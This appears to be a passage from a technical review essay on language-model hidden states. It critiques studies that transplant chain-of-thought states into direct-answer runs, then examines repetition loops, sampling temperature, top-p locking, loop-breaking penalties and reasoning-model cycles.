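Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 1,319 school mathematics problems with two prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without, and Qwen solved 89.2% with and 19.8% without.

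For each problem, the team took the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning, at one layer, and copied it into the direct-answer run at the same layer, replacing the state of the prompt's last token. The model then continued normally, with the question still in its context. The team repeated this for every reasoning token, at every second layer and the last one.

At least one transplant led to the correct answer for 99.5% of problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. For Llama, this includes all but six of the 211 problems on which the original reasoning had failed. These figures are much less impressive given the number of attempts, roughly 2,800 per problem for Llama. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for 99.6% of problems.

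The success rate of individual transplants is more informative. It averaged 20% to 31% for Llama and 25% to 34% for Qwen, depending on layer depth. Llama's rate is well above its direct-answer accuracy, but Qwen's is only modestly above its own. When Llama's original reasoning had failed, an average of 12.6% of transplants worked (median 8.1%).

The team also tested whether any large disturbance would produce the right answer. They took about 65,000 successful transplants and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the state matters.

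### A stored solution or a fresh start

Transplants may work because the hidden states contain the solution, as the title suggests, or because they make the model reason step by step, which it can do well when the prompt allows it. In Llama, 62.5% of transplants that led to a full written solution succeeded, compared with 10.8% of those that led to a bare answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%), although the last quarter contains more of the solution. States from verbs also worked better than those from numbers in a calculation.

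In one problem, Josh buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Llama's original reasoning gave a profit of \$120,000. After a transplant from the word "increases" at layer 32, the model wrote a new calculation and got the correct answer, \$70,000. Layer 32 is Llama's last, so the transplant could only affect the next token. The model generated the rest as usual, so typing the same first word into the direct answer should have had the same effect.

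For Qwen, the last layer had the highest success rate, at 35.3%, so some of the reported success must come from choosing a good first word. Two controls would help separate the explanations. One would supply that word without changing any hidden state, and the other would transplant a state from the reasoning for a different problem. If either worked equally well, the transplant wouldn't need to contain the solution.

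### A direction for each question

In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They called a reasoning state "recovering" if transplanting it gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. For each question, they averaged the two groups separately and combined the averages into a direction:

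$$d\propto \bar h_{\text{recovering}}-0.5\,\bar h_{\text{failed}}.$$

They then rotated the last prompt token's hidden state to point along $d$, keeping its length fixed. They did this once, near the end of the network, before the model generated any text.

| Average accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
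| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated models wrote 19 tokens per answer on average, compared with about 200 or more for step-by-step reasoning. Of the questions each model had answered incorrectly with both ordinary prompts, Llama solved 64% and Qwen solved 70% when rotated.

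But the comparison with step-by-step reasoning is unfair, because the method uses the correct answer to build each direction. Suppose a model can only guess at a yes-or-no question, and half of the transplanted states make it answer "yes" and half "no". If the correct answer is "yes", the states that produce "yes" are labeled "recovering", and a direction built from them will probably make the model answer "yes". The researcher has then supplied the answer through the choice of states. Of the 25 tasks, 22 are yes-or-no, true-or-false or multiple choice, so this could explain much of the gain. The failed average also fits this explanation. With it, Llama answered only 7% of the true-or-false logic expressions correctly, far below chance.

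The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, since few wrong calculations reach the right number by chance. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86% with the question's own direction, and the model wrote short calculations. The average direction for the task also raised accuracy, to 32%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the particular question. The average direction may mainly make the model write out its work.

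Nobody can yet use these directions to solve new questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. Rotating the state at every generated token instead of once lowered accuracy. A full rotation towards the recovering average reduced it to 6% in both models.

### Moving a point and bending a path

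The transplants show that changing one hidden state where an answer begins can change the whole answer. The noise experiments show that small differences in the states of earlier tokens can eventually change a word. Lu and colleagues also changed replies in conversations by limiting how far hidden states could move along one direction. These experiments all change the positions of hidden states, but none shows that the curvature or directness of the path affects the text.

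Moving a single hidden state changes both its position and the bends in the path around it, so either could cause an effect on the text. King and colleagues came closest to separating the two. When they shifted single hidden states, curvature and next-token uncertainty changed together only if the shifts followed the path's recent movements. This held after they adjusted for how much each kind of shift changed the curvature. The team sees the result as evidence that curvature matters. But if curvature alone controlled uncertainty, an equal bend in any direction should have the same effect, so the result suggests that the direction of the shift matters too.

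Sun and colleagues' method of pushing solutions back towards an ideal path doesn't show whether directness itself matters either, because it also moves states closer to typical positions for correct solutions. Gjølbye and colleagues leave causal control over paths for future work. A researcher could test directness by keeping the text and the first and last hidden states the same while making the states in between take a longer route. The changes would have to reach the cache for the model to use them. Directness itself would matter if these changes altered the continuation more than equally large changes that left the route's length the same.

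## Repetition loops in text and in hidden-state space

Small language models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding. Farid ran GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open research model of similar size, on 40 prompts each, and 37 of each model's 40 runs ended in a loop. The repeated part was typically 22 or 23 tokens long. One shorter GPT-2 loop repeated the ten-token sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power."

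### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself, and a cycle is a set of states that the system visits repeatedly in the same order. Because the context keeps growing, both terms can only describe recent tokens or hidden states. For tokens, a cycle of period $k$ means that $y_{n+k}=y_n from some point on. Text that keeps repeating "the" has reached a fixed point in this sense. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) uses such a definition and counts how many random starts lead to a token that maps to itself.

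Hidden states almost never repeat exactly, so the most a loop can show is that $\|h_{n+k}-h_n\|$ becomes very small.

An attractor also has to draw in nearby states. A repeated sentence doesn't show that this happens, because one unusual token might take the text out of the loop permanently. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that claims about regions of attraction are more fragile in language models than in systems whose update rule is specified directly, because text and sampling come between one state and the next.

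### Why a loop gets stronger

In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues measured an effect they called self-reinforcement, in which a model becomes more likely to write a sentence the more often it already appears in the context. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fed each model up to 200 copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of every next token in the pattern. After 200 copies, the typical odds in favour of continuing the pattern ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. Most of the sentences came from Wikipedia, so repeated text can produce the effect even when the model didn't write it.

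Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Training data can strengthen this tendency. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of continuing any loop it had entered kept rising, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant.

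### The temperature needed to escape

Suppose that the repeated token's logit is higher than that of its only serious competitor by a gap $\Delta$. The softmax function gives the chance of leaving the loop at that step:

$$P(\text{leave})=\frac{e^{-\Delta/T}}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}\approx e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Over $N$ such steps, the expected number of chances taken is about $N e^{-\Delta/T}$. Escape becomes likely when this number reaches 1, which happens at

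$$T\approx\frac{\Delta}{\ln N}.$$

For a gap of 6 and 1,000 steps, the temperature is 6/6.91, or about 0.87:

| Temperature | Chance of leaving per step | Chance of leaving within 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.0045% | 4% |
| 0.87 | 0.10% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 0.25% | 92% |

With a million steps, a temperature of 0.43 would be enough. A model that seems stuck in a short answer may therefore only need more steps.

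Physicists use the same exponential, the Arrhenius law, for a particle that random jostling eventually knocks out of a well. Farid fitted the law to measured loops and recovered their gaps with a correlation of 0.997. Farid notes that the law follows almost directly from the softmax, so the fit is mainly a check on the calculation. The size of the gap and how it changes still had to be measured.

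In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle had a median of 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, a single competing token would be sampled over the top token about 33%, 0.9% and 0.07% of the time at those gaps. The gap levels off at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. Because it levels off, the model will leave the loop given enough time, whereas a steadily growing gap could trap it forever.

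The simple rule needs two corrections for real loops. First, the gap varies within a cycle, and most escapes happen where it is smallest, so $N$ should count cycles instead of tokens. Second, the chances of the many weaker competitors add up. Counting only one competitor overestimated the temperature needed for an even chance of escape by a median of 37% in GPT-2 and 39% in Pythia-160M.

### Larger models: fewer loops, deeper loops

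Farid repeated the test on Pythia models of different sizes, which share their training data:

| Pythia model | Gap after levelling off | Temperature for an even chance of escape in 16 cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 |

Larger models are harder to get out of a loop, but Pipis and colleagues found that they loop less often. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, a distilled Qwen reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for the 32-billion version.

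The two results are compatible because entering a loop and staying in it are separate events. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a long loop: the chance of entry times the per-step chance of staying raised to the power of the loop's length. Suppose 40% of answers enter a loop. If the chance of staying is 99.9% per step, about 30% of all answers are still looping 300 steps later. At 99% per step, only 2% are, so a small change in the chance of staying can affect the number of long loops more than a large change in the chance of entry.

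### Samplers that remove the exit

Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, up to the point where their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.95, top-p sampling always chooses it because every other token has been discarded, whereas ordinary sampling would leave the loop 5% of the time at that step.

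Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this happens at every token. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions measured, but none did under ordinary sampling. The hidden states and logits were the same in both cases, so whether a loop is inescapable depends on the sampler as well as the hidden-state path.

Loops can also last without a lock. When Qwen3-4B generated structured outputs such as tables and lists at a temperature of 0.6 with no tokens discarded, 53 of 360 looped until they reached the length limit. With the developer's recommended sampler, 59 did.

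### Why removing loops didn't rescue the text

Farid designed three controllers for GPT-2. The first raised the temperature when a loop began. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive compared with human writing. The second deleted the loop and sampled a different first token. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature continuously. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, depending on the starting temperature, compared with 82% at a fixed temperature of 0.8.

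Farid argues that the controllers fail because they change the randomness while the repeated text stays in the context. This fits the first controller but not the second, which deletes the repeated text. A simpler explanation for the second controller's failure is that GPT-2 tends to produce familiar phrases at low temperatures even when it isn't in a loop. Raising the temperature enough to prevent this brings GPT-2 close to the point where it becomes incoherent. At temperatures of both 0.6 and 0.9, fewer than a quarter of its texts were coherent.

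Chen and Wang had more success by penalising the particular continuation that keeps recurring. Their penalty grows exponentially with the number of times the same token has followed the same 24 tokens. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five newer models, 319 looped until they hit the length limit with the default samplers, and one did with the penalty. Accuracy on mathematics stayed at its usual level in the two models tested. The penalty interferes when a user wants repetition. On a copying test, successes fell from 126 to 76 out of 160 in one model and from 120 to 62 in the other.

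### Hidden states inside a loop

To see whether the path closes as well as the text, Farid compared each last-layer hidden state with the state one period earlier:

$$d_c=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{n\in\text{cycle }c}\|h_n-h_{n-k}\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|h\|}.$$

| Median return distance | First cycle | Twelfth cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.060 | 0.008 |

After that, the distance stayed near 0.01 because the context was still growing. The states within each cycle also remained distinct. On a plot of the ten-token loop about wealth and power, each of the ten states converges along its own track, so the path approaches a cycle of separate points rather than a single point.

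The distance between unrelated tokens gives a baseline for these numbers. Two hidden states with the same length and a cosine of $c$ have a relative distance of $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.885 between random tokens in GPT-2's last layer, which gives a relative distance of 0.48. The first-cycle value of 0.51 is therefore about what unrelated tokens would produce, and the later fall is large. Pythia's 0.060 may likewise reflect states that all point in nearly the same direction, in which case its loop tightened about sevenfold, not fortyfold.

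In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same convergence in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They compared the hidden states of identical tokens, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one repetition to the next. Their cosine similarity rose to nearly 1 and the distance between them shrank towards zero. Simple classifiers could tell looping states from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy, but so could a program that searches the text for repeated sentences.

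Attention helps explain the convergence. The model attends mostly to the start of the context and to recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are all part of the repeated text, it reads nearly the same keys and values in every cycle. *LoopGuard* (2026) shows attention narrowing to thin stripes over a short repeated passage at the end of the context. It calls this head locking and tries to break the loop by changing the key-value cache.

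### Paths and neurons that lead into repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024) reported "repetition neurons", MLP units that become active as repetition starts and continues. Suppressing them reduced repetition. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, looked for such units in 23 models and needed 20 to 61 per model to recognise repetitive text with 97% to 99% accuracy. Strengthening these units, or the main pattern of activity among them, made every model tested more repetitive.

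The team then followed a text token by token through the space of these activations. In its main example, the path moves from ordinary writing towards a repetition region as the text nears the repeated phrase, then stays there. Some such movement is guaranteed, because the team chose the units for their ability to separate repetitive from normal text. One path also can't show how often the movement begins before a reader would notice the repetition.

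*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that signs of repetition first emerge in early layers. The paper compares the updates that layers make at positions one repetition apart, and identifies the early layer where these differ least relative to ordinary text. But in a loop, those two positions contain the same token, while in ordinary text the method mostly compares neighbouring tokens, which differ. Early layers depend heavily on the token, so this contrast would appear even if they played no part in causing the loop.

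Their intervention, which weakened selected coordinates at that layer, is better evidence. It reduced loop rates by 57% on average. However, most of the loops came from images or prompts designed to make the model repeat itself. Matéo Mahaut and Francesca Franzon reported in 2025 that natural and induced repetition rely on different mechanisms, so an intervention that reduces one may not reduce the other.

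### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model can get stuck because restarting is easier than finding the next step. Pipis and colleagues illustrate this with a training set in which the correct step follows 70% of the time and a restart 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five. Each gets 14%, so greedy decoding always chooses the restart, which has 30%. In their graph experiment, this kept greedy accuracy at 5.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

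A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the model still hasn't learned the right next step. In a version of the task that allowed exploration, the trained model needed 67 tokens on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would need 25.

A model can also repeat its reasoning without repeating the exact words. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B on 18 school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2. The model kept rephrasing the same check, and 13 answers ran out of tokens, although no answer contained an exact loop.

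Duan and colleagues looked for similar loops in hidden states. They averaged the last-layer states over each sentence, grouped the averages into 200 clusters, and followed the path from cluster to cluster. In the example they plot, the path began to cycle before the text repeated word for word. They describe the model as caught in a "semantic attractor". However, the sentences at this stage were already close paraphrases, so an attentive reader could also have noticed the loop from the text.

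They also built an alarm that adds up the classifier's evidence from sentence to sentence:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r).$$

Here $x_i$ is the classifier's score for sentence $i$, and $r$ is its average score in normal reasoning. Across eight models, the alarm detected 64% to 76% of loops early, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, and went off in 24% to 34% of normal solutions. Half of the test solutions contained loops. If only 5% did, an alarm with a 75% detection rate and a 28% false-alarm rate would be right about one in every eight times it went off. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also become more frequent before these loops, so counting them would be an obvious baseline.

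### When coming back is useful

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) introduced the cluster method that Duan and colleagues used, but they viewed cycles more favourably. They turned each solution into a graph whose nodes were clusters of reasoning steps, and counted how often the path left a node and later returned to it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B made about five such returns per solution, while its base model rarely formed cycles. Cycles were more common on harder problems, and the larger distilled models had both more cycles and higher accuracy.

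A model can return to a cluster without repeating a thought. One cluster contained sums such as "Total chairs: 22 + 66 = 88" and "Total sofas: 20 + 64 = 84", so a solution that adds up chairs, multiplies something and then adds up sofas forms a cycle while still making progress. Another cluster contained steps beginning with "Wait", where the model was rechecking its work.

Longer solutions also produce more cycles by chance. If each step fell into one of 200 clusters at random, about 16% of 10-step solutions would return to an earlier cluster, compared with 57% of 20-step solutions and over 99% of 50-step solutions. Reasoning models write more steps, especially on hard problems, so a fair comparison would use solutions of equal length.

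Some cycles are unhelpful. The 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to the hardest problems all contained cycles, yet it was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model switching back and forth between languages. Counting returns doesn't separate useful checks from pointless ones, so a monitor would also need to measure whether each return adds anything new.

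### Whether the hidden states collapse

"Collapse" describes the text of an exact loop well. It describes the hidden states only in the limited sense that states one period apart become almost identical, while states within a period stay distinct. The repeated text may be what makes those states almost identical. Copied sentences make a model's predictions more rigid even when the model didn't write the sentences, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that copying one sentence many times lowers the dimension of the path through next-token probabilities.

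A stronger claim is that the hidden states collapse first and cause the text to repeat. The interventions show that internal activity affects how much a model repeats itself, but not that the collapse comes first. The best evidence for that order is the cycling that Duan and colleagues found before exact repetition, but the meaning of the text was already repeating by then. To test the claim, researchers could run a separate embedding model on the same sentences and check whether its embeddings start cycling as early as the hidden states do.
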